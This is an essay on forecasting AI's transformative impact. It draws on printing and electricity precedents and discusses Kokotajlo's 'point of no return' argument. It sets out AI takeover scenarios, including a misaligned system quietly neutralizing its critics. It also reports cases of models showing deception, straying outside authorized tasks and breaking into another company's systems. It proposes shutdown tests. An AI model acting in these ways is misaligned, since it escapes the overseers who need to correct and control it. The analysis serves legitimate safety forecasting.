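Johannes Gutenberg set up a printing press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Prices then fell much more slowly. By one estimate, book prices in the Netherlands had fallen to a third of their original level by 1500 and to a sixth by 1800.

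Economists have found no clear rise in national income or productivity from printing. This is less surprising given how little people spent on books. If books accounted for 0.1% of spending, a two-thirds drop in their price would save buyers less than 0.07% of their income on the books they already bought. But that calculation leaves out whatever people learned from the books.

In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) looks for those wider effects by comparing cities. He combines records of where printers worked before 1500 with estimates of city populations at 100-year intervals. Few records of local incomes survive, so he uses population growth as a sign of prosperity. Deaths outnumbered births in most cities of the period, so they could grow only by attracting migrants, who tended to go where they could earn more.

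Before any adjustment, cities with early presses grew about 20 percentage points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600. Printers looked for wealthy backers and reliable customers, so they might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway. Dittmar therefore adjusts for differences such as a city's size, its access to the sea or a river, and whether it had a university or was a capital. The adjusted estimate is 0.19 log points, meaning a press made a city about 21% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. The same cities had no statistically significant growth advantage in the century before 1500.

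Cities with and without presses could still have differed in ways that nobody recorded, so Dittmar also uses distance from Mainz. Casting type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and for decades only Gutenberg's associates and the people they trained knew how to do it, so printers were more likely to reach cities near Mainz. If distance from Mainz affected a city's growth only through its chance of getting a press, it works somewhat like a lottery for presses.

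The calculation is a division. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of distance, which means going about 2.7 times as far, lowers the chance of an early press by 6 percentage points and lowers growth in the next century by 0.03 log points:

effect of a press ≈ −0.03 / −0.06 = 0.5 log points

With unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58, which would make a city 78% larger. He also repeats the exercise using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gives a statistically significant result.

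The 78% figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.29 and a 95% range from about 1% to more than 200%. The check on growth before printing is also weaker than it looks. Between 1400 and 1500, each one-unit increase in log distance went with 0.05 log points less growth, a larger difference than after 1500. That estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant, but cities near Mainz may already have had an advantage. The evidence for some effect is reasonably good, and the estimate of about 20% seems a safer guide to its size.

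Dittmar concludes from these results that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the 16th century. This assumes that printing cities did not grow at the expense of others. If a press in one city drew merchants away from a neighboring city, the comparison would show a large difference even though the two cities together had gained nothing. Such a shift could also explain part of the contrast with national income.

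Ports benefited most. By 1600, ports with early presses had grown to about four times the size expected from the growth of other ports, though there were only 16 of them, so this estimate is uncertain too. Away from the coast, the advantage was small and could have been due to chance. Dittmar attributes the ports' advantage to merchants learning from printed books how to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, was for young people going into trade. Long-distance trade gave people a way to profit from printing, as redesigned factories did with electricity.

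The number of presses may not be the best measure of printing's spread, either. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar follows more than 7,000 printing firms and finds that when the owner of an established firm died, new printers entered the city's market and competition increased. A city with one protected printer and a city with ten competing printers would both count as having adopted the press.

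### A revolution that lowered growth

Martin Luther's calls for church reform appeared in 1517, about 67 years after Gutenberg's first press. Printers produced pamphlets in everyday German, and Luther became the first best-selling author. Historians argue that the Reformation could not have spread without printing.

Religious conflict then badly damaged some cities that had adopted printing early. During the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), the output of German presses fell by about 80%, and parts of northeastern Germany lost up to 30% of their people. German cities with early presses grew by about 30% between 1500 and 1800, compared with 55% for other German cities.

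Dittmar argues against adjusting the figures for the war as if it were an unrelated disaster, because people used printing to spread the ideas they later fought over. Some of printing's largest effects on society therefore lowered the growth of the cities that had it.

Protestantism could also have distorted the main result if it both encouraged people to read and helped cities prosper. Dittmar controls for each city's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther lived, and the link between distance from Mainz and growth stays the same. He also finds no clear evidence that German cities near Wittenberg were more likely to get a press after 1517, though existing presses there may have printed more.

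### Printing above electricity

Silver places printing at level 9 on his scale and electricity at level 8. Most of the economic evidence points the other way:

| Measure | Electricity, on sale from 1882 | Printing, from about 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Half of factory power after 37 years | Presses in 205 cities after 50 years |
| Productivity | Surge in factories after about 40 years | No clear change |
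| National output | No lasting jump in growth | No clear change |
| City growth | n/a | Faster growth over the following 150 years |
| Energy | Less energy per dollar of output after about 40 years | No visible jump in Morris's series |
| Silver's level | 8 | 9 |

Part of the explanation is that economic measures work badly for printing. It was a tiny industry, the statistics for the period are poor, and religious war hid some of the gains. Its most valuable effects may also have come centuries later, through other inventions. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Dittmar cites, considers the press one of the most important inventions for making existing knowledge easier to access, though he too thinks its measurable effect on the whole economy was small.

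Suppose cheap books brought the industrial revolution forward by 50 years, and output per person grew by 1.5% a year once it began. Everyone afterwards would be 1.015^50, or about 2.1, times as rich as they would otherwise have been at the same date. Growth accounting would assign this gain to steam, railroads and electricity, because those were the technologies in use when incomes rose.

Nobody knows whether printing brought the industrial revolution forward by 50 years or by five. China had printed books for centuries before Gutenberg and did not have an early industrial revolution. Ranking printing at level 9 for speeding up industrialization depends on an assumption about what would have happened without printing, and historians can make different assumptions.

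Printing has also had over 400 years longer than electricity to change society. Electricity has been on sale for 144 years, so a fair comparison would rank printing at the same age, in 1594. By then the Reformation had split Europe, but Galileo had not yet studied the sky with a telescope. Electricity is still gaining credit for computers and AI, which could not run without it.

The contrast is a good reason not to treat output as a complete measure of transformation. It doesn't show that printing belongs above electricity, because the ranking has no way to test this. But printing is a precedent for the LEAP experts' expectation that AI will rank high while growth stays ordinary.

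### Two winners

Electricity and printing make slow starts look promising because we already know that both succeeded. Many inventions start slowly and stay unimportant. Suppose 20 inventions all look exciting, four of them eventually transform the economy, and none of the 20 affects productivity in its first 15 years. Seeing no effect from one of them after 15 years doesn't help a forecaster predict whether it will succeed, because its chance of being one of the four is still 20%.

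The category of general purpose technologies doesn't solve this problem, because people usually add a technology to the list after it has succeeded. David and Wright worry that the list, which now includes lasers and the factory system, has become too long. They doubt that there have been so many separate revolutions.

The length of a lag also depends on when one starts counting, and a historical average doesn't show which date to use. The productivity surge came about 40 years after Edison's first sales, but some 90 years after Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind the generator in 1831. For AI, a 40-year lag would end in 1996 if counted from the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, and in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

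Many of the gains from steam and electricity came from later inventions. Watt's engine needed high-pressure steam, and the electric motor needed the assembly line and cheap power from regional grids. A forecaster in 1882 would have had to predict the assembly line and regional grids in addition to the motor.

### How fast AI might spread

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion", studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. These lags end when a country adopts a technology, so they don't include all the time that firms then need to reorganize. In the United States, factories had electric motors almost at once, but the main gains didn't come until the 1920s.

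AI had an easier start than electricity because most offices already had computers and internet connections. The St. Louis Fed estimates that generative AI assisted up to about 5% of US work hours two years after ChatGPT came out. Electric motors took about 18 years to reach a similar share of factory power. The comparison is rough because it sets hours of work against horsepower, but the difference in speed is large.

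AI could also differ in kind from earlier technologies. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that general purpose technologies usually change societies gradually and unevenly, but thinks AI could become revolutionary if it eventually replaces human labor. The IMF (2025) considers AI both a likely general purpose technology and a new way of coming up with ideas, which might bring further inventions sooner.

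Rapid adoption would not by itself bring rapid gains. In 1919, electric motors supplied half the power in American factories, yet output per hour had grown by only 12% in the previous ten years, less than in either of the two decades before. Many owners had bought motors without changing how the work was done. An office would be in a similar position if everyone used AI to write the same reports for the same managers to approve in the same order.

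## Whether the measures move before the decisions on alignment

Electric motors showed up in factory statistics about 40 years after Edison's first sales. The delay did little harm, because an owner who missed the early signs could still redesign the factory in 1925. People may not be able to postpone decisions about AI alignment this way. If they lose the ability to correct AI systems before growth picks up, even a perfect forecast of growth would put the deadline for those decisions too late.

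Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in two essays in late 2020, while doing research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The shorter one, *The date of AI Takeover*, is about the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day may come years before any AI holds political power.

In one of his examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman system and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon finish their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. An AI takeover may still be years away, but it is already too late to prevent one. Much weaker AI could also make it too late if persuasion tools made public debate so tribal that no government would take the risk seriously.

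Growth would visibly rise in another of his examples, in which narrow AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than alignment techniques do. But the profits behind that growth would be so large that slowing down would become politically impossible.

When a point of no return arrives depends on who is trying to turn back and what power they have. A few hundred researchers might run out of options in 2029, while a government able to shut down data centers still had some. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return relative to the influence his own side has now, and he allows that this influence could fade over several years or may already have been fading for years.

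This makes the date very hard to settle. Historians in 2040 could agree on everything that happened in 2031 and still disagree about whether anyone could have changed it. Forecasters therefore look for a substitute that agencies publish, and many use gross world product (GWP).

### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo rejects that substitute in the longer essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He starts from the claim that faster growth and a point of no return caused by AI would both be effects of AI's capabilities. Fusion power or space mining could in principle speed up the world economy instead, but he thought this unlikely within about 20 years.

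The capabilities that speed up an economy may be different from the ones that cause people to lose control, though, and each effect follows the capabilities behind it after its own delay. Anyone who uses the date of one effect to estimate the date of the other has to show that the two sets of capabilities arrive close together and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo compares extrapolating GDP to predict AI with extrapolating the world's temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

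The argument doesn't establish which effect comes first. To address this, he lists ways people could lose control while growth still looked normal. Several of them depend on price. He imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy all year would cost about $88 million, which a government or political faction might pay for a brilliant strategist. But to replace an engineer who costs $50 an hour, the AI would have to become 200 times cheaper.

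Taking power can be faster than accelerating the world economy, which requires firms to design and test products, build factories and compete with established companies. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not even need to conquer anything if it could neutralize the people who oppose it, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group that writes blog posts. To do that, a misaligned system would only have to support the many respected people who were already saying that its safety measures worked.

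Other scenarios don't involve a scheming AI. Rival superpowers could keep their best AI for military use, so that little of it reaches the market. People could cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose, and Kokotajlo points out that dozens of governments and groups can already do that, while none can accelerate world growth. AI could also speed up research so much that laboratories build several better generations of systems, at least one of them dangerous, before firms have put the first to work.

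He concludes that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth accelerates, but stresses that it might also come years after. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the same essay on another site, he says more firmly that it will *probably* come first, and that most of the risk lies in the scenarios where it does.

### Conquest at ordinary growth rates

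Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Many of the people under European rule had lost their chance to change the outcome at least 150 years before an economist would have noticed faster growth in world output.

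Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who defines a slow takeoff by doublings of world output, objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly five times the world's average rate in the two thousand years before 1000 CE. Someone watching the leading countries would have seen a warning that was not visible in the world total. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than gross world product, and that the precedent supports his argument less than he had thought.

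He admits that it is also unclear what in the 17th century would correspond to a failure of alignment. The case is still a useful counterexample to the idea that control of the world can't change hands while world growth is ordinary.

### How much the delays matter

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Let a single AI capability lead to both effects. Growth accelerates 5 years later on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the point of no return follows after 2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the delays are independent and follow bell curves, the difference between them has a mean of 5 − 2 = 3 years and a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 years. The chance that the point of no return comes first is the chance that this difference is positive:

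Φ(3 / 3.6) ≈ 80%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Now let the point of no return require a harder capability that arrives 4 years after the one that drives growth. The mean difference becomes 5 − (4 + 2) = −1 year, and the chance falls to 39%. Other gaps give other answers:

| When the capability behind the point of no return arrives | Chance that the point of no return comes before growth accelerates |
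|---|---|
| 2 years before the one behind growth | 92% |
| At the same time | 80% |
| 2 years after | 61% |
| 3 years after | 50% |
| 4 years after | 39% |
| 6 years after | 20% |

Bell curves are a little unrealistic here because they allow an effect to come before its cause. Gamma distributions, which exclude negative delays, give 83% and 35% for the two main cases if the means and standard deviations stay the same. Nobody knows how large the gap between the capabilities is, and it matters much more than the shape of the curves.

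Growth also has to show up in published figures before anyone can act on it. A nine-month publication delay raises the chance that the warning comes too late from 80% to 85% in the first case and from 39% to 47% in the second. Decision-makers also need more than a few weeks' notice. If an alignment research program takes three years to produce anything useful, growth would have to accelerate at least three years before the point of no return. The chance of that is about 5% in the first case and 29% in the second, even without the publication delay.

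### The case that the economy moves first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects large economic effects to come before the point of no return. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will therefore build one that is nearly as good, and that AI would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. On this view, growth is a reasonable indicator of the other effects, including the dangerous ones.

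He doesn't treat this as certain. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano also disputes the length of the delay. He argued, according to Kokotajlo's review, that AI products will take far less time to develop than past products did, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better systems exist. If growth followed its capability by 1 year on average, with a standard deviation of 1 year, the 80% in the calculation would fall to 33% and the 39% to about 1%.

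If Christiano is right that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, a doubling during 2030 would require output to double first between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. With growth of 3.1% in 2026, output would have to grow by an average of about 25% a year over the next three years. Someone who shares his view should therefore read ordinary growth in 2026 as evidence that AI able to double the economy in a year won't arrive by 2030. The same figure is weak evidence for someone who agrees with Kokotajlo, or with the argument in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* that AI may barely affect the economy until it is close to transformative.

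Another objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take over, so it should become useful in some of those ways first. Kokotajlo replies that a few useful products won't change world economic growth. AI might have to automate 30% of human tasks to change it, and by then it could well have the skills for at least one route to a point of no return.

Whether this reply works depends on the number of routes. Suppose AI has mastered a random 30% of tasks, and each route requires three particular tasks. The chance that AI has mastered all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If there is only one route, growth almost certainly comes first. If there are 50 independent routes, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.973^50, or about 75%. Kokotajlo's long list of scenarios is an argument that there are many routes, but several of them rely on persuasion, so they are far from independent.

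He has a weaker answer to the objection that every substitute for the point of no return is imperfect and GWP is at least concrete. He prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. He proposes to judge the speed of takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have given people a warning, how worried people are, and whether progress is spread over many projects. These conditions are clearly relevant to alignment, but he concedes that they have no precise resolution criteria, so forecasters who disagreed could not settle a bet on them.

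He was more receptive to the suggestion that forecasters watch the market value of AI companies, which he called a significantly better proxy than GWP. Investors pay for the profits they expect, so share prices can move before output does. Data center spending has jumped since 2022 while economic growth has stayed ordinary, which fits that idea.

### When institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues have a different reason to doubt that society will change suddenly, which is that people and organizations move slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers treat such bottlenecks as something to study and improve, for instance by asking what hinders testing drugs in computer simulations. They also think that slowing change can provide valuable time.

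*My AI Opinions*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, estimates how long such delays could be for office work. It defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be under 10.

Slow adoption can strengthen Kokotajlo's argument, though people often cite it as a reason for calm. If institutions add five years to the growth delay but nothing to the delay before the point of no return, the chance that the point of no return comes first rises from 39% to 87% in the harder-capability case. If they add five years to both delays, the chance stays at 39%.

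So the disagreement is partly about whether the obstacles that slow a hospital or a bank in adopting new technology would also slow a loss of control. They probably would if firms and agencies handed over control gradually. They would do much less to slow a system that acted from inside one laboratory or had to persuade only a few officials. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that society can also protect itself by becoming more resilient, the point of no return comes later than it would seem from considering alignment alone.

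### What prompted decisions in 2026

Companies and governments made several decisions to hold back AI systems in 2026, so we can check what they were responding to.

In April, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had indeed jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

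On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

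| Decision | What prompted it | US output growth | Labor share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | A leap in the model's hacking ability | 2.2% in 2025, the latest full year | 53.4% in the second quarter |
| June 12: US government orders two Anthropic models withdrawn | National-security powers, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.2% in 2025, the latest full year | 53.4% in the second quarter |
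| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter | 53.0% in the third quarter |

The government's reasons are the hardest to establish. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models.

Most of the quarterly figures in the table did not exist yet when people made these decisions. News of a record-low labor share came out in September, but the reasons given for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were about the model's behavior.

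OpenAI made another such decision after an actual incident. According to *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company paused some training after discovering that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup.

These cases show what decision-makers acted on, but not when alignment became decision-critical, or whether it has. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what people might do with it, which is a different problem from a model pursuing the wrong goals. The government's order lasted 19 days. The most important choices might be less visible, such as how much a company spent on alignment research in 2023, and no test result or statistic prompted anyone to announce those. People can also respond only to the tests they have, so a danger that no test covers would not appear in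 the table.

### The share of AI research led by AI

If both growth and the point of no return follow from AI's capabilities, a measure of what drives those capabilities should move before either. One candidate is the amount of AI research that AI does itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Between the first and second quarters, the labor share fell by only 0.6 points.

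The company published it alongside measurements of how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems and how it divides its computing power. Сизов reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at the same time in August, that Claude worked alongside staff on about 90% of their work, and that 6% to 12% of computing power, depending on the type of research, went to monitoring safety. These figures are more directly relevant to alignment than GDP because they concern whether people could notice and stop a misbehaving system.

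If Claude's 26% of the research took no time and the rest took as long as before, the same research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require a share of 50%, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. Two readings are too few to predict reliably when the share might reach 90%. A straight line through them reaches it in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is common when a technology spreads, reaches it in early 2027.

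The largest weakness is that the ratings come from Anthropic's own models. If Claude clearly led 200 of 1,000 pieces of work and arguably led another 120, the share would be 20%, 26% or 32%, depending on whether the rating model counted none, half or all of the doubtful cases. If the company replaced its rating model between two readings, the share could rise by several points with no change in the work. A new rating model couldn't explain a rise from 1% to 26% unless there were far more doubtful cases, so the increase is probably real, but the exact level is very uncertain. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because a high share impresses investors and a low one makes it easier to argue that a model is safe to release.

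The kind of work AI does matters as much as the amount. Most tests of progress toward self-improving AI use tasks whose answers a program can easily check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Claude might therefore lead a quarter of the work while people still supply most of the new ideas.

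The measure still improves on what came before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review notes that Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer measure how close it was to automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead. One of them never directly answered whether Claude had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

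By November, METR had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An indicator near the cause can therefore be early and still leave well-informed people unsure whether it has crossed its threshold.

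Outsiders have less evidence to work with. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If these evaluators rated the same sample of work every few months by a fixed rule and published the result, forecasters could bet on the share without relying on Claude to settle the bet.

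## Four imagined futures read by every measure

The real economy of 2026 gives each measure only one reading, which makes it hard to see what any of them would miss. We can compare them better by applying them all to the same invented versions of 2040. The figures describe the United States:

- *Quiet automation:* AI does most research and programming. Output grows 3.5% a year, the labor share is 50%, and AI uses 12% of electricity.
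- *Robot boom:* Automated factories build more automated factories, and this industry grows 30% a year. The labor share is 20%, and total energy use doubles every three years.
- *Lost control:* People can no longer correct or shut down the most advanced AI systems. Growth is still 2.5%.
- *Burst bubble:* Spending on data centers pushed growth to 5% for two years and then collapsed. People still lead most research, but AI uses 10% of electricity.

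The 3.5% is economists' forecast under rapid AI progress, from a study by Karger and colleagues, and the 12% is the LEAP experts' median forecast for 2040.

Italics in the table mark judgments. The panel column assumes that the Forecasting Research Institute repeats its planned 2030 vote in December 2040, with the same descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

| Future | TRS level | Likely panel vote | Growth of 15% in a year? | Labor share | Energy |
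|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet automation | *8 or 9* | *Split between moderate and rapid* | No (3.5%) | 50% | AI uses 12% of electricity |
| Robot boom | *9 or 10* | *Rapid* | Yes (*about 19%*) | 20% | Total use grows 26% a year; *AI's share could be high or low* |
| Lost control | *10 in hindsight, perhaps 8 at the time* | *Rapid* | No (2.5%) | *About 50%* | *AI uses 10–15% of electricity* |
| Burst bubble | *7 or 8* | *Slow or moderate* | No (5% at the peak) | *Low 50s* | AI uses 10% of electricity |

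### Opinions about the same world

Three of the four futures could end up at level 8 on the TRS. Quiet automation resembles electricity, which changed how people worked without a lasting jump in national growth. Some panelists would compare the burst bubble to the internet, which lasted beyond its investment bust. Lost control belongs at level 10 by Silver's description, since AI would have taken humanity's dominant position, but panelists who hadn't noticed would rate only the AI they could see and might choose level 8. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, LEAP's experts gave level 8 the highest probability, so the level they rated most likely is compatible with both a mild outcome and a disastrous one.

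The panel vote concerns capabilities, so it separates the burst bubble from the robot boom fairly well. Quiet automation is harder to classify because the rapid scenario combines automated research with very capable robots. If AI could do the research but not physical work such as plumbing, each panelist's vote would depend on how much weight they gave to robots.

None of the three descriptions fits lost control, where AI has escaped human direction. Even in the rapid one, people still set the "high-level vision". Panelists would probably choose "rapid" for both lost control and the robot boom, because AI would be extremely capable in both.

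### A robot boom that starts quietly

A growth threshold picks out the robot boom and puts the other three futures together. Even the robot boom would cross fewer thresholds than its 30% figure suggests, because that figure applies only to automated industry. If the rest of the economy grows 2% a year, total growth is

*s* × 30% + (1 − *s*) × 2%

where *s* is automated industry's share of output. The labor share gives a rough value for *s*. Suppose automated industry pays almost no wages and the rest of the economy still pays workers 53% of its output, about the share for US nonfarm businesses in 2026. For the overall labor share to be 20%, automated industry has to produce about 62% of output. Total growth is then about 19%. That is just enough for a four-year doubling, but slightly below Open Philanthropy's range of 20–30%.

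Early in the robot boom, when automated industry produces only 5% of output, the same arithmetic gives total growth of 3.4% and a labor share of 50%. Those are almost exactly the figures for quiet automation. Total growth would first reach 15% about 12 years later, even though automated industry had been growing 30% a year all along. In those early years, a forecaster could tell the two futures apart only by looking at the output of automated industry separately.

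In the burst-bubble future, growth of 5% at the peak would look more transformative than the 3.5% of quiet automation. It would also match what LEAP's median expert expects for advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Averaging growth over several years helps to rule out a bubble. If output grew 5% a year for two years, fell 3% in the next and then grew 2% a year for two more, the five-year average would be 2.2%. But this is close to the 2.5% growth in the lost-control future, so a forecaster who relied on the average would still not notice that people had lost control.

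GDP growth could also stay ordinary in the lost-control future because GDP doesn't count everything AI systems do. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek responds to forecasts of explosive growth by asking "growth in what?" and points out that economists defined GDP from a human-centered perspective. If AI systems ran a large research program for their own purposes on computers that companies had already bought, statisticians might record almost no additional GDP.

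### Fifty percent of what, and twelve percent of what

A labor share of 20% would be an unmistakable change, but 50% is close to the present level. A share of 50% in 2040 would be slightly higher than in 2026 by the measure based on gross domestic income, and three points lower by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure. Even that fall would be smaller than the long-run trend implies, since another 14 years of decline at the average pace since 2000 would bring the Bureau's figure to about 47%. The labor share therefore barely helps distinguish between quiet automation, lost control and the burst bubble.

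AI's share of electricity is hardly better. It differs by two percentage points between quiet automation and the burst bubble, and counting differently could remove most of that gap. If the 10% covers only servers, adding cooling and power losses brings it to about 11.4%. The gap would also be smaller in world figures. Data centers of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Brookings, compared with 4.7% in the United States. If that ratio held, 12% and 10% of US electricity would be about 3.8% and 3.2% worldwide.

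In the robot boom, AI's share might be lower than in the burst bubble, because factories and robots would use so much of the power. Total energy use is the better measure there, as long as the threshold isn't too high. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) used a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year as a sign of extreme change. The robot boom would take three years to double energy use, so it would fall far short of that threshold even if it happened worldwide. Lost control would register only if the AI systems or their opponents shut down much of the power supply. The survey's eight AI experts gave each such extreme event a median chance of more than 18%, while its ten superforecasters gave less than 0.5%.

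### Three questions that separate them

No single measure separates all four futures, but three yes-or-no questions can. One should identify the robot boom:

> Will real GDP in any of the ten largest economies of 2026 exceed its previous high by 15% or more in any year from 2027 through 2040? The International Monetary Fund's April 2041 figures will determine the answer, or the World Bank's latest figures at the end of 2041 if the Fund publishes none. If neither publishes figures, three economists named by both sides in 2027 will decide by majority vote.

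The question covers single countries because a boom in one might barely raise world growth. It excludes small economies because accounting can distort their figures. Ireland's GDP, for example, rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets there.

Another question is needed to distinguish the burst bubble from futures in which AI does most of the research. Existing statistics do this badly. Surveys of AI-assisted work hours would miss a program that an AI system wrote while its user slept. LEAP asks what share of sales of newly approved drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs, but Murphy and colleagues note that drugs have taken 10.5 years on average to get from the first clinical trial to approval. AI could therefore take over drug research in 2035 without much effect on those sales by 2040.

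Benchmarks respond faster, but they also go out of date. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey had even closed. A threshold chosen from such a test in 2026 would probably be far too easy by 2040. A better question would use a fresh sample of real work:

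> Did AI lead more than half of a random sample of 1,000 research and software projects that US organizations finished in 2040? METR will draw the sample, ask human reviewers to rate the projects by a rule published in 2027, and report the result by June 30, 2041. If METR does not, the Forecasting Research Institute will commission the same audit by the end of 2041.

With 1,000 projects, chance would move the result by up to about three points in either direction. The harder problem is that nobody conducts this audit today, so the people asking the question would have to arrange and pay for it. LEAP's question about how often scientific papers discuss AI offers a precedent. If nobody updates the original study by January 2031, the institute will repeat it or pay someone else to do so.

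The remaining question has to distinguish lost control from quiet automation. LEAP's risk survey, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, contains several possible substitutes, but none fits well. One is about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which would be hard to reconcile with steady growth of 2.5%. Another is about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050, but panelists most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which could happen in any of the four futures.

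The survey also asked how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Human dictators could raise that number without any loss of control over AI, and an AI system that secretly influenced elected officials might not change it.

A more direct approach is to test whether people can still turn the systems off:

> In an unannounced test in 2040, did staff at each of the ten US companies with the most AI computing power shut down their most capable AI system for an hour and then run an earlier version in its place? A report by METR, due by March 31, 2041, will settle the question. If METR publishes none, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute will count. If neither has published by June 30, 2041, the answer is no.

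The last sentence treats the absence of a report as a warning. LEAP uses a similar default for the Millennium Prize Problems. Its question resolves to "no" if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, publishes no credible report of a solution. In the shutdown question, the default covers the case where companies depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. It could also produce a false alarm if the inspectors merely lost their funding.

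The wording matters because a narrow question can exclude the event people had in mind. LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's *initial* release on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models because the company had already released them. Similarly, if a shutdown question didn't require an earlier version to run, a company might count as in control even if it had no safe system to go back to.

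These are the answers we would expect:

| Future | Growth of 15%? | AI led most projects? | Shutdown test passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet automation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot boom | Yes | Yes | *Yes* |
| Lost control | No | *Yes* | *No* |
| Burst bubble | No | No | Yes |

Each future has a different combination of answers. But the robot boom's description doesn't specify who controls the factories, so its "yes" on the shutdown test is an assumption. If that answer were "no", the combination would be yes, yes, no, which would describe a fifth future with both explosive growth and a loss of control.

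### Too late for lost control

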